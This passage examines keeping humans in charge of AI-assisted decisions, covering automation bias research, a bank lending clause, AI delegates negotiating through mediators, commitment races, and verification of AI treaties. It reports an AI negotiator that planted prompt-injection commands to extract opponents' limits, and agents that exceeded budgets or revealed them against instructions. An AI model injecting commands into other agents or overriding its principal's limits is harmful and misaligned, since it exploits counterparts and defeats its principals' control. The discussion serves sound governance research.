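All of these rules assume that a person who can overrule a machine will do so when it is wrong, but people often don't. Psychologists have known for decades about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had students watch the gauges in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag an event, the students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students who faced the same events without an aid.

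Experience makes reviewers less likely to follow wrong advice from an AI, but not reliably enough. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, showing them ratings that supposedly came from an AI, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80 per cent of the time when the suggested rating was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent. Part of the gap is a benefit, since good advice also raises scores. But a reviewer whose job is to catch errors matters most when the advice is wrong, and in those cases even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time.

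The same thing happens in hiring. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose among job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with AI advice that was neutral about race, participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, in up to 90 per cent of cases.

Reviewers also react to the extra work an objection brings. In *Bias in the Loop*, an experiment with 2,784 participants, Beck and colleagues (2025) required some participants to correct every AI error they flagged. These participants engaged less with the task and accepted more of the wrong suggestions. A loan officer who must write a memo to disagree with the AI, but only has to click to agree, has much the same incentive.

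However, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested 605 people in the Netherlands in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* and found that those given an algorithm's prediction were no more likely to follow it than those given a human expert's. People may defer to advice whoever gives it, in which case adding a second reviewer who sees the first one's verdict won't help much.

Outside the laboratory, employers can make real review impossible whatever the reviewers' psychology. The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report's account of how its system worked. If the figures are right, licensed doctors signed off every refusal but read almost none of the files.

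Ben Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and argued that people cannot provide the oversight these policies require. He also argued that the promise of oversight makes it easier to adopt a faulty system and shifts the blame for the system's mistakes to the reviewer. Green would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

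Aligned AI may make this problem harder. An officer who reads 20 files a day will encounter an error about once every ten working days if the AI's advice is wrong in one file out of 200, but only about once every five months if it is wrong in one out of 2,000. An officer who sees only good advice for five months has little reason to keep checking it.

### One clause in three drafts

Suppose that two banks want to keep people in charge of consumer lending. Each bank receives 200,000 applications a year and its AI would refuse 80,000 of them. They begin with one line:

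> No bank shall refuse a loan solely by means of an AI system.

An officer who spends five seconds confirming each refusal satisfies this clause. The work takes 111 hours a year, which costs about 7,000 if an officer costs 90,000 a year and has 1,500 hours for reading files. The clause also misses offers that amount to refusals. A bank can offer a loan at 40 per cent interest, knowing nobody will take it, and truthfully report that it refused no one.

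Their next attempt deals with the five seconds:

> A loan officer shall spend at least ten minutes reviewing each refusal, and may reverse it.

The bank now needs about nine officers, at a cost of 800,000 a year. But an officer can leave the file open for ten minutes while answering emails. An officer who does read the file sees the AI's recommendation first, and may know that colleagues who reverse too many refusals don't get promoted. The limit also still doesn't cover the offer at 40 per cent.

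Each bank could then ask its own AI for the easiest way to obey the draft in name only, and the two banks could close any gaps the AIs found. This would improve on human drafting. However, an aligned AI works for its bank, and a bank that means to cheat will hide the best loophole its AI finds until after the signing.

A third draft might read:

> 1. This clause covers every application that ends in a refusal, an offer on worse terms than the applicant requested, or a withdrawal on the bank's advice.
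> 2. Before seeing any AI score or recommendation, a loan officer shall read the application and record a decision with reasons. The officer's final decision binds the bank.
> 3. No officer shall decide more than 20 applications a day, and no officer's pay or promotion shall depend on agreement with the AI.
> 4. For every 20 genuine files, the bank shall add one test file with a wrong recommendation. If officers catch fewer than 70 per cent of these errors in any quarter, the bank shall halve the daily limit.
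> 5. An applicant may have a second officer decide again without seeing the earlier result.
> 6. A committee of named people shall approve every change to the lending criteria.

The test files give each officer about one error a day to find, however good the AI becomes. They also expose rubber-stamping quickly. An officer who approves everything will miss ten errors in a row, while one who catches 70 per cent of errors has only about a six-in-a-million chance (0.3¹⁰) of doing so. This only works if officers can't recognise the test files and the bank doesn't tell them which ones they are.

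Even so, the draft leaves approvals to the AI and lets it choose whom to invite to apply. If a bank never advertises in poor districts, fewer people there will apply, so it will have fewer applicants to refuse. The committee could also approve criteria it doesn't understand, which would make its review nominal too. A later AI that designs whole products might fall outside these definitions.

If officers at a bank that obeys the limit spend 20 minutes on each file, the 80,000 genuine files and 4,000 test files take 28,000 hours. If one applicant in 20 asks for a second decision, and each takes half an hour, that adds 2,000 hours. The bank needs 20 officers for this work, which costs 1.8 million a year, or about 15 per loan granted. Applicants may also have to wait days for an answer that a rival's AI gives in a minute.

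Mistakes may cost the bank more than salaries. If officers grant 4,000 loans of 20,000 each that the AI would have refused, the bank lends an extra 80 million. If the AI was right and these loans lose 3 per cent, the bank loses 2.4 million on top of salaries, and some borrowers have debts they cannot pay. If the officers were right, the bank earns money that the AI would have turned away. Neither bank will know in advance who is right. In the bad case, obeying the clause costs 4.2 million a year. With a one-in-four chance of discovery, the penalty for ignoring it would have to exceed 16.8 million, whereas about 27,000 would have been enough to enforce the one-line draft.

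## Negotiating through AI delegates

Every number in the banks' third draft would cost one bank more than the other. A bank with simple applications, where each officer could properly read 40 a day, would need twice as many officers under a limit of 20. A bank that lends mostly to the self-employed would lose nothing, because its officers need the extra time anyway. The first bank might accept the limit if the second paid part of the cost or settled for fewer test files. AI delegates could look for trades like these.

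### From instructions to a proposal

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes how such a negotiation might run:

1. Each principal tells its delegate openly what it wants. The delegate reads the relevant documents and asks about important points they leave unclear.
2. The delegates bargain through a neutral mediator, a separate AI system run by a third party that both sides trust. The mediator can hear one side's secrets and use them to look for a deal, but does not pass them on.
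3. If something important comes up that a delegate cannot judge on its principal's behalf, it goes back and asks.
4. The delegates return with a proposal and an explanation of what it would take to get more. The principals decide whether to accept it.

Forethought thinks that people could start by using AI delegates to negotiate small matters, such as the temperature of an office, but that nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes talks would need.

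The procedure depends on principals being able to say what they want. AI agents should make searching, communicating and contracting cheaper, as *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) argues, but they cannot act on wishes they don't know. The paper compares selling a house with buying one. A seller mostly cares about the price and how soon the sale goes through, while a buyer may care about dozens of things, from schools to natural light, and small errors in describing them add up. Similarly, a bank's board can state its salary costs to the nearest thousand, but it will find it much harder to say how much it values having officers who still know how to judge a borrower. If its delegate has a precise figure for salaries and only a vague wish to keep that skill, it may give up the skill to save on salaries.

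The mediator addresses Fearon's problem of hidden strength, since each side can reveal its position to the mediator without its rival learning it. An online essay, *LLMs as Trusted Mediators*, imagines AI companies telling a mediator in confidence how far their systems have come. The mediator would run on hardware that lets the companies confirm which program is handling their secrets, but the hardware can't check whether what a company reports is true.

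Forethought admits that principals will sometimes gain by misleading the mediator. Suppose one bank would pay up to 60 for the other to keep human review, and the other would do so for as little as 20. A mediator that splits the difference proposes 40. If the first bank claims it would pay at most 50, the mediator proposes 35, which saves that bank 5. But if the other bank had needed 55, the same lie would have prevented a deal worth 5 to the two banks combined.

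A better rule than splitting the difference helps only up to a point. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that, when each side's valuation is private and either might be the higher, no rule can secure every worthwhile deal if both sides take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises them. If each bank's figure is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100, the best possible rule closes a deal only when the buyer's figure exceeds the seller's by at least 25. It misses 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the least valuable, so it still captures 84 per cent of the total gain. Human negotiators also bluff, so an AI mediator that lost this much could still do better than they do.

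The proposal can reveal secrets. A company that is offered worse terms than it expected may infer that its rival is closer behind than it thought. If it rejects the proposal, it may cut safety, as the leaders do in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and take more risks than it would have without the talks.

Forethought cites the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind presented in 2024, as an early version of an AI facilitator. Small groups in Britain wrote their opinions on political questions. The system drafted statements that it predicted the group would endorse, the participants criticised the leading one, and the system revised it. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and the groups became less divided. But the participants had no money at stake, so they had little reason to misstate their views, and endorsing a statement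 did not commit them to anything.

Mediators also do more than look for acceptable terms. Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed professional mediators, who have no formal authority and must rely on persuasion and trust to steer the parties, often improvising when the parties get emotional. The researchers also explored how AI agents might help, and concluded that the agents would change the mediators' difficulties but not resolve them.

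### Letting people buy restraint

If bargaining cost almost nothing, people harmed by competition could take part too. The economist Ronald Coase argued that when bargaining costs little, people can settle harms without a regulator. Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* argues that personal AI agents could make this practical. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

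One of his examples is a delivery driver who wants to take a short cut through a residential street. Suppose the short cut saves the driver 4, while the lorry's fumes do 6 worth of harm. If the residents have a right to clean air, the driver would have to pay them at least 6, so the driver takes another route. If the driver has a right to use the street, the residents can pay the driver between 4 and 6 to stay out. The lorry stays off the street in both cases. Thirty households would never organise to collect such a small sum today, but their AI agents could do so at once.

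Insurance customers could buy human review in the same way. If 200,000 of them were each willing to pay 10 a year for it, and it cost their insurer 1.5 million a year, the customers and the insurer would have a gain of 500,000 a year to share. The insurer could then keep its reviewers whatever its rivals did.

The lorry example shows that somebody has to decide who holds a right before anyone can sell it. Europeans who have a right to a human decision could charge the insurer for giving it up, whereas people without that right would have to pay for something they used to get free. Krier regards who starts with the right as a political choice, and accepts that it can change the outcome as well as who pays, because wealth affects what people can offer. For example, a poor farmer who needs cash now may accept a small payment to let a factory pollute his land.

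This problem is serious if the harm is gradual disempowerment, because the people who most want to buy back human control may have lost their wages to AI. Krier suggests that governments could provide basic agents to people who can't afford them, much as they provide public defenders, or give everyone an allowance of computing credits. He would settle some community questions by equal votes rather than by who will pay most. An agent provided for free can argue a poor person's case well, but that person still needs something to offer in the negotiation.

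One person can also hold up a deal that needs everyone's consent. The last homeowner to sign with a developer, for example, can demand a very high price. Krier proposes a bargaining club, in which each owner privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, software turns these into a single offer, and everyone gets the same price. He thinks owners would then have no reason to exaggerate, but if everyone must consent, an owner could still gain by exaggerating. Suppose three owners would accept 10, 20 and 60. The common price has to reach 60, so the third owner can raise it by claiming 80, at the risk of losing the sale.

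Coasean bargains are also harder to reach when people disagree about the harm. *The Quiet Hand of Regulation* (Andrei and Garlappi, 2025) proposes payments that depend on what happens later. For example, insurers that automated more than average would make payments and those that automated less would receive them, at a rate that depended on a public measure, perhaps the number of claim refusals that courts overturned. Such a scheme would suit a dispute like the one between Greenblatt and Kulveit over gradual disempowerment. It would work less well if the harm became visible only after it was irreversible.

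Krier would have the state prohibit catastrophic risks rather than let people bargain over them. He also relies on the state to enforce contracts, which leaves largely open how two rival states could enforce an agreement with each other.

When AI agents make an action easier, everyone can end up worse off. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of job applicants whose agents write a tailored letter for every vacancy. Each applicant has a good reason to use an agent, but employers then receive so many applications that they find it harder to choose. Shahidi and colleagues conclude that AI agents "are not guaranteed to make markets more efficient". Obadia (2026) is more hopeful. In a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, Obadia envisions AI agents as "our faithful representatives" that negotiate and verify on people's behalf.

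### What happens when the delegates are unequal

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every negotiator ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences in their performance came from the instructions. The negotiators held about 120,000 negotiations. Some were over the price of a chair, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Others, such as those between a landlord and a tenant, covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

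Negotiators instructed to be warm reached agreement more often. When they did, they got a smaller share, but in negotiations over several issues they earned more overall because fewer of their talks failed. Dominant negotiators got more out of the deals they made. The entry with the best combined score prepared thoroughly before each negotiation and took care not to reveal its preparation. It reached agreement 81 per cent of the time and ranked near the top for both the value it created and the value it kept.

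The entry that kept the most value cheated by planting commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal what they would accept, a technique called prompt injection. Its opponents rated dealing with it among the worst experiences in the competition. A mediator that held two banks' secrets would be a much more valuable target for the same attack.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, varied the models instead. They had nine models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and property, with the buyer given a budget and the seller told the wholesale cost. DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, was the benchmark. Weaker models selling to it received 9.5 per cent less on average than it did when selling to a copy of itself, and weaker models buying from it paid 1 to 2 per cent more. The average deal in this comparison was worth 1.4 million dollars, so the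 percentages mostly reflect property prices.

Some agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over the buyer's budget in 12 per cent of cases, and the much stronger GPT-4.1 did so in 2 per cent. Other buyer agents told the seller their budget and ended up paying more than the list price. Some kept haggling after the seller had named its lowest price, until they reached the 30-round limit. AI delegates don't get tired, so they lack one of the reasons human negotiators settle.

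Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a small market in real goods that the company ran among its employees in December 2025. Its Claude models interviewed 69 people about what they wanted to buy and sell, then traded for them with a budget of 100 dollars each. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars. They didn't check with anyone before agreeing, and one man got the same snowboard he already owned.

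Anthropic ran three more versions of the market in which the deals did not count. In two of them, it randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5, then its most capable model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus users completed about two more deals each than Haiku users. For the same item, an Opus seller got 2.68 dollars more on average and an Opus buyer paid 2.45 dollars less, each about an eighth of the mean price of 20 dollars. Instructions to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

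People with the weaker agent did not notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus deals 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in another, 17 preferred the results from Opus and 11 those from Haiku. A split at least this favourable to Opus would occur by chance about one time in six. The participants were volunteers trading small items with colleagues, and a bank would examine a contract much more closely. Still, the result suggests that step four of Forethought's procedure, where principals approve the proposal, protects them less than it seems to, because they can reject terms they dislike but can't easily tell when a better delegate would have got more.

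### Whether better reasoning makes cooperation harder

These experiments concern who does well in a negotiation. Public goods games come closer to testing Duvenaud's question of whether collective action gets easier or harder as everyone gets smarter.

In one such game, each player has 100 points and either keeps them or puts them into a pool, which the experimenters double and share out equally. With four players, someone who contributes 100 points gets only 50 of them back. As in the insurers' prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by keeping the points, whatever the others do, yet everyone ends up with 200 if all contribute and only 100 if nobody does.

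Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 per cent of the time, while o1, a reasoning model that works through a problem before answering, contributed 20 per cent. Prompting GPT-4o to reason in a few steps cut its contributions by almost half. Reasoning was also associated with less cooperation within the Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude families.

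That is roughly what game theory predicts for a single round without penalties, so it may only show that reasoning models understand the game. *Corrupted by Reasoning*, by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025), gave models a better chance to cooperate, with many rounds and the option to join a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another. Several ordinary models kept up high levels of cooperation. The o1 models did badly, even though they could have joined the group where free-riders could be punished. This is more worrying for the optimistic claim that smarter parties will see the value of enforcement and choose it.

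Both studies used models that developers have since surpassed, and newer ones could be more or less cooperative. A more basic problem with applying the results to AI delegates is that the models in these games had no principal. A bank would replace a delegate that gave away its money 96 per cent of the time, so some of what looks like cooperation in the game would, in a delegate, be a failure to serve its principal. Conversely, an aligned delegate whose bank wants a pact would try to secure one, even if the same model would keep its points when it had no principal.

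A better test would give each delegate a principal with stated interests, let the delegates sign agreements that carry penalties, and measure how the principals fare. It would also pair models from different developers. Two copies of one model may cooperate because they reason alike, and that would be weak evidence of how the delegates of two rival states would behave.

### Races to commit

Duvenaud's AI diplomats were in a precommitment race, which people also call a commitment race. As before, peace would save their two polities 100 million between them, but suppose that each diplomat can now either stay flexible or bind itself to demand 60 million. In millions, with the row player's payoff first:

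| | Rival stays flexible | Rival demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| **Stay flexible** | 50, 50 | 40, 60 |
| **Demand 60** | 60, 40 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this Chicken, after the contest in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Demanding 60 is the better choice if the chance that the rival will demand 60 too is below one in five. A diplomat does better still if it commits to 60 first and proves it, because its rival will then take 40 rather than get nothing.

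Both diplomats can see this, so both want to commit first. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2019 that agents may even want to commit before they have thought through the consequences, because a rival may commit while they are still thinking. If both diplomats commit before either learns what the other has done, both get nothing.

Greater speed can make a collision more likely. Suppose both diplomats bind themselves at random moments within 30 days, and each needs a day to confirm what the other has done. About 7 per cent of the time they collide, because the second binds itself before it can confirm that the first has. If faster AI shortens the period to two days but confirmation still takes one, the figure rises to 75 per cent. A diplomat that expected a collision would rather accept 40, so its rival has a reason to look reckless.

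Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed a partial remedy in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and Conitzer call one safe if this holds however the delegates play, so the principals don't need to predict what the delegates will do.

Suppose the polities agree that, if their diplomats clash by both demanding 60, the arms race will continue under a ceiling on spending, which saves each polity 30 million. On its own, this agreement would leave both polities worse off. In the original game, neither diplomat can gain by changing its behaviour if each demands 60 a fifth of the time. They then clash 4 per cent of the time, and each polity can expect 48 million. The ceiling makes a clash less costly, so that rate rises from a fifth to a half. The diplomats then clash a quarter of the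 time, and each polity can expect only 45 million.

Oesterheld and Conitzer solve this by changing the delegates' instructions as well. The polities tell their diplomats to negotiate as though a clash would still leave the polities with nothing. The diplomats then clash as rarely as before, but each clash does less damage, so each polity can expect 49.2 million.

The diplomats still clash, though, and the polities must agree on the ceiling. Different ceilings may favour different sides, so choosing one could start another commitment race. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) showed that delegates able to read each other's code can avoid some of this by renegotiating when their demands conflict. Under certain assumptions about what the players believe, each side gets at least what it would get from the efficient deal it likes least, which is 40 million here.

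Each polity also has a reason to cheat. If one secretly tells its diplomat that a clash is really worth 30 million, and the other diplomat keeps to its instructions, the first diplomat does best by always demanding 60 million, which gives its side an expected 54 million. The polities therefore need a way to confirm what each has told its diplomat, and that the diplomat negotiating is the one they inspected.

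## Checking that the parties comply

If the two banks sign their third draft, each will want proof that the other's loan officers really decide. Even if each bank let the other's engineers count its AI chips, read its electricity meters and confirm which model it runs, the engineers wouldn't learn whether an officer reads a file before refusing a loan. Most research on verifying AI agreements is about computing power, but checking how much of it a party uses, or what model the party trains, doesn't show who makes the decisions inside a firm or ministry.

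Counting chips can't show whether people or an AI make a firm's decisions, as a rough calculation for a bank illustrates. Suppose a model performs 200 billion operations for each word or part of a word it handles, and a loan application takes 5,000 of these. If the bank receives 200,000 applications a year, the model needs 2 × 10²⁰ operations to handle them. One H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, could perform them in under a month at a twentieth of its top speed. The bank could therefore hand all its lending decisions to an AI with no visible change in its use of computing power.

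Training a leading model takes thousands of chips for months, which leaves plenty of evidence for inspectors to find. A limit on training would not keep people in charge of lending, but it would slow the arrival of systems that can do loan officers' work for less money.

### What inspectors can learn about computing

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, describes a scheme in which each state first declares its large stocks of AI chips and what it has used them for. Inspectors then check that the declared work took place as described, that it obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did no other large job, and that the state has no large stock of undeclared chips. A state that meant to cheat would do so where inspectors were least likely to notice. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of breaches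 of the first three kinds but only 30 per cent of undeclared stocks, the real chance of catching such a state is close to 30 per cent.

The paper proposes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover the whole task:

| Layer | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chips | Which programs a chip ran | Inspectors may distrust the chips' maker, and older chips may need replacing |
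| Taps on the network between chips | Whether the data passing between chips fits the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors such as power meters | Whether the declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | They observe the chips only from outside, so they are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that employees know about | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
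| Interviews with employees | Accounts that contradict each other | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Breaches that the other state won't help anyone to find | Third parties cannot easily check the findings |

The sensor layer works like an audit of a company's cash. Inspectors rerun random pieces of the declared training on chips they trust and check whether they get roughly the same results. They then add up the computing that all the declared work should have taken and compare the total with what the power readings imply. A large gap suggests that the chips were also doing something else.

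The agreement determines how large a gap inspectors can ignore. A site with 10,000 H100s has 900,000 chip-days of computing in 90 days. If the sensors are accurate to 2 per cent, 18,000 chip-days remain in doubt. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, about half an H100's top speed, that is roughly 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. This is a small share of the site's computing, but more than one draft treaty would allow for an entire training run. Baker and colleagues therefore think sensors best suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

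They also expect that states could get round all the chip, network and sensor methods until research advances substantially. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start sooner because they need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about the work. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If AI takes over the engineering, fewer people will be in a position to report a breach.

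Engineers have begun testing the technical layers on real hardware. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the current flowing into an Nvidia H200 to check whether the chip is doing the work its owner declared. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the traffic of a whole group of chips without a processor that both sides have to trust. Inspectors would still have to work out whether the recorded traffic matched the declared work and whether that work was allowed.

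Power readings alone are ambiguous because climate simulations and financial models, like AI training, keep chips busy for long periods. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no published study has measured how often inspectors would mistake these other workloads for AI training. That error rate matters a great deal when cheating is rare. If one of 1,000 sites were cheating, a test that catches 95 per cent of cheats but also flags 2 per cent of honest sites would produce about 20 false alarms for every real one. Such an alarm justifies a request for clarification, which Baker and colleagues suggest as the first step before closer inspection, a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty.

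All these methods depend on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals and found that they focus more on chips already under supervision than on finding the rest. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. The research organisation Epoch AI used satellite images, permits and company documents to locate the sites that hold 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. It traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but inspectors would still need to know which buildings hold them. Epoch looked only for large sites, so governments with sales records and spies could find more. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect the search for hidden chips to be the first part of verification to fail as agreements cover smaller amounts of computing.

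Governments could first practise on a narrower problem, confirming that exported chips are where the buyer says they are. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes doing this with video inspections and live tours in which an auditor directs the camera. The same methods could later serve an AI treaty, though they can only detect violations, not enforce the treaty.

### The thresholds in MIRI's draft treaty

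The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI, expects superhuman AI built with present methods to cause a catastrophe. In November 2025 it published a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building it. MIRI's *Summary* gives three thresholds, which count the operations used in training:

- Above 10²², a developer must report its code, data and plans, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve the run on site. An international technical body then monitors it and can pause it.
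- Above 10²³, the draft bans post-training, which means further training of an existing model.
- Above 10²⁴, it bans all training.

These limits are strict, since developers had already trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations by 2025. Developers could keep using those models but could not train successors near that scale.

Owners would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, into a site open to inspection. Sixteen H100s running at half speed need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. The limit would therefore allow small experiments without supervision, while an unsupervised banned run would be very slow. But satellites can reliably spot only groups about 600 times larger, so finding groups near the limit would depend on compulsory registration, sales records and informants.

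A state that suspects a breach can ask for a challenge inspection, a visit at short notice. Once the treaty's Executive Council approves, the suspected state has 24 hours to open the site. The council at first consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so either could block a visit to its own territory. The other could still draw conclusions from the refusal. Baker and colleagues note that under nuclear non-proliferation rules, a refusal to cooperate can create a presumption of guilt. Under the draft, both powers also continue their own intelligence work, so neither relies entirely on inspections.

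Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out the full proposal and argue that it would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now. They think today's chips probably have security flaws that would defeat remote monitoring and that secure ones might take two to five years to develop, so the draft begins with inspectors who have continuous physical access. They expect sites with 10,000 chips to be easy to find, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. They also do not know how hard it would be to monitor the use of existing models, as opposed to the training of new ones. Under the draft, if no method gives enough assurance about a group of chips, the owner must switch them off.

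For delegation, what existing models do is the whole question, and the draft barely limits it.

### Finding out who decides

To learn whether the loan officers make the decisions themselves, an inspector has to study how they behave, starting with the decision log. Under the banks' clause, an officer records a decision with reasons before seeing the AI's recommendation, so the log should show those events in that order, and no more than 20 decisions a day. If an officer recorded all 20 in the ten minutes before five o'clock, the officer didn't read the files.

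Overrides, in which an officer departs from the AI's recommendation, are harder to interpret. If officers never override the AI, its recommendations may be excellent or the officers may not be checking them. The banks' procedure allows a better measure because each officer decides twice, once before seeing the recommendation and once after. Suppose officers at first disagree with the AI in 800 of 10,000 files and then give way in 790 of them. Their first opinions may be independent, but the AI's recommendation decides nearly every disputed file. If they give way in only 400, and their reasons deal with the facts of each case, they are plausibly treating the recommendation as advice. The time they take is also evidence, since an officer who gives way two seconds after the recommendation appears has not reconsidered the file.

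An inspector should supply the test files that the clause requires, so that the bank does not control its own test. If officers catch 70 per cent of the errors in 100 test files, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points either way. With 400 files it falls to about 4.5.

The inspector can test the AI's influence more directly with closed files. The bank decided these cases long ago, so the test harms no applicant. The inspector gives each of 200 applications to two officers, telling one that the AI recommended approval and the other that it recommended refusal. If officers refuse 70 per cent of applicants when told the AI recommended refusal and 30 per cent when told it recommended approval, the recommendation shifts the refusal rate by 40 percentage points. If both figures are near 50 per cent, the officers are mostly deciding for themselves.

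Interviews and whistleblower programmes carry over from computing agreements almost unchanged. Baker and colleagues think they are well suited to showing whether a company follows practices that plainly affect its employees' daily work. Reading the loan files is such a practice, since every loan officer knows whether anyone does it. In an interview, the inspector might ask an officer to explain one of last week's refusals without looking at the notes. A clause that keeps 20 officers in their jobs also helps inspectors, because each officer is a potential witness.

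The inspector could also have the bank switch the AI off for a day. If the officers clear most of their usual files and make no more mistakes than before, the bank could still take lending back from the AI. If not, the bank depends on the AI, however good its logs are. This test comes closest to Duvenaud's worry about people whom institutions no longer need. Repeating it every year would show whether the officers' skill was fading.

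A ministry that handles visas or benefits could produce the same kinds of evidence. Military decisions are much harder to verify. Inspectors checking an agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear launches would have no log of launches to sample. They could at most study exercises and the design of the command system, which states guard more closely than almost anything else.

### How many decisions to check

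Nobody can reread all 80,000 of a bank's refusals, but a random sample goes a long way. If a share r of decisions break the rule, the chance that n random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

If 2 per cent of a bank's refusals break the rule, an inspector who checks 149 of them at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation. At 20 minutes a file, that takes about 50 hours. If only 1 per cent break the rule, the inspector needs to check 299 for the same chance. Checking 149 works about as well for a bank with eight million refusals as for one with 80,000.

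This assumes that the inspector recognises every breach in the sample. If half the improper decisions look proper on inspection, the inspector needs 299 checks to detect a true rate of 2 per cent, the same number as for a rate of 1 per cent when every breach is recognised. If nine in ten look proper, the number rises to about 1,500.

A single breach doesn't show that a bank is cheating. If honest mistakes affect 0.5 per cent of files, a sample of 149 will contain at least one mistake about 53 per cent of the time. The banks would do better to agree on a larger sample and a tolerable number of breaches. In 1,000 files, honest mistakes would produce about 5 breaches, while a bank that broke the rule 2 per cent of the time would produce about 20. If the inspector raises an alarm at 11 or more breaches, the chances of accusing an honest bank and of missing a cheating one are each about 1 per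 cent.

Sampling suits routine decisions. But if the danger is a single unauthorised decision among 80,000, checking 149 of them at random has about one chance in 540 of finding it, so an inspector would have to examine every decision that could do grave harm on its own.

### Why honest logs can hide formal approval

Even if nobody at the bank falsifies anything, its officers may be doing little more than approving what the AI would have done anyway, and this is hard to detect when the AI is good. If the AI is wrong in one file out of 2,000, an officer who catches every error and one who catches none will leave identical records in the other 1,999. An inspector would need nearly 6,000 ordinary files for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one where the records differed, which is more than a year's work for one officer. Test files are quicker, but they contain only the errors that somebody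 thought to include.

A log that begins when an officer opens the file also omits what the AI did earlier. By then the AI may have summarised the applicant's history, chosen which documents to include and helped to write the lending criteria. Even a lender that relied heavily on SCHUFA's credit scores could truthfully record that a person had signed every refusal. The inspector therefore has to trace a decision back to the person or AI that selected the facts and set the criteria.

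Officers change too, and one who has seen the AI's answers to 10,000 files may have learned to predict them, so that her first decision usually matches a recommendation she hasn't seen. The log doesn't show whether she has become a better judge of credit or has picked up the AI's mistakes along with its skill. Learning to predict the AI is a serious loss if the banks want officers mainly to catch its errors, but it may be a gain if they want people who could run the lending themselves.

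AI could at least read records that inspectors don't have time to read. Forethought imagines systems that compare an institution's internal records with its public claims and flag contradictions or departures from normal procedure. People would then review the serious ones. At a bank, such a system might notice that officers had given the same reason, word for word, for 9,000 refusals. Forethought suggests that closer oversight might have prevented the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty IT system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. It thinks AI can already do the basic work fairly reliably, but that institutions that manipulate their own records would be much harder to check.

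### The confidential AI auditor

Neither bank wants its rival's inspectors reading its customers' files, and states have even more secrets to protect. Forethought suggests that the two sides jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it may answer. For example, they might ask whether, in at least 98 per cent of refusals, officers recorded a decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. The auditor reads everything the first bank has, asks for whatever seems to be missing, and reports its conclusions to both banks, along with how good its access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it. The operator then deletes the bank's data from the auditor's servers.

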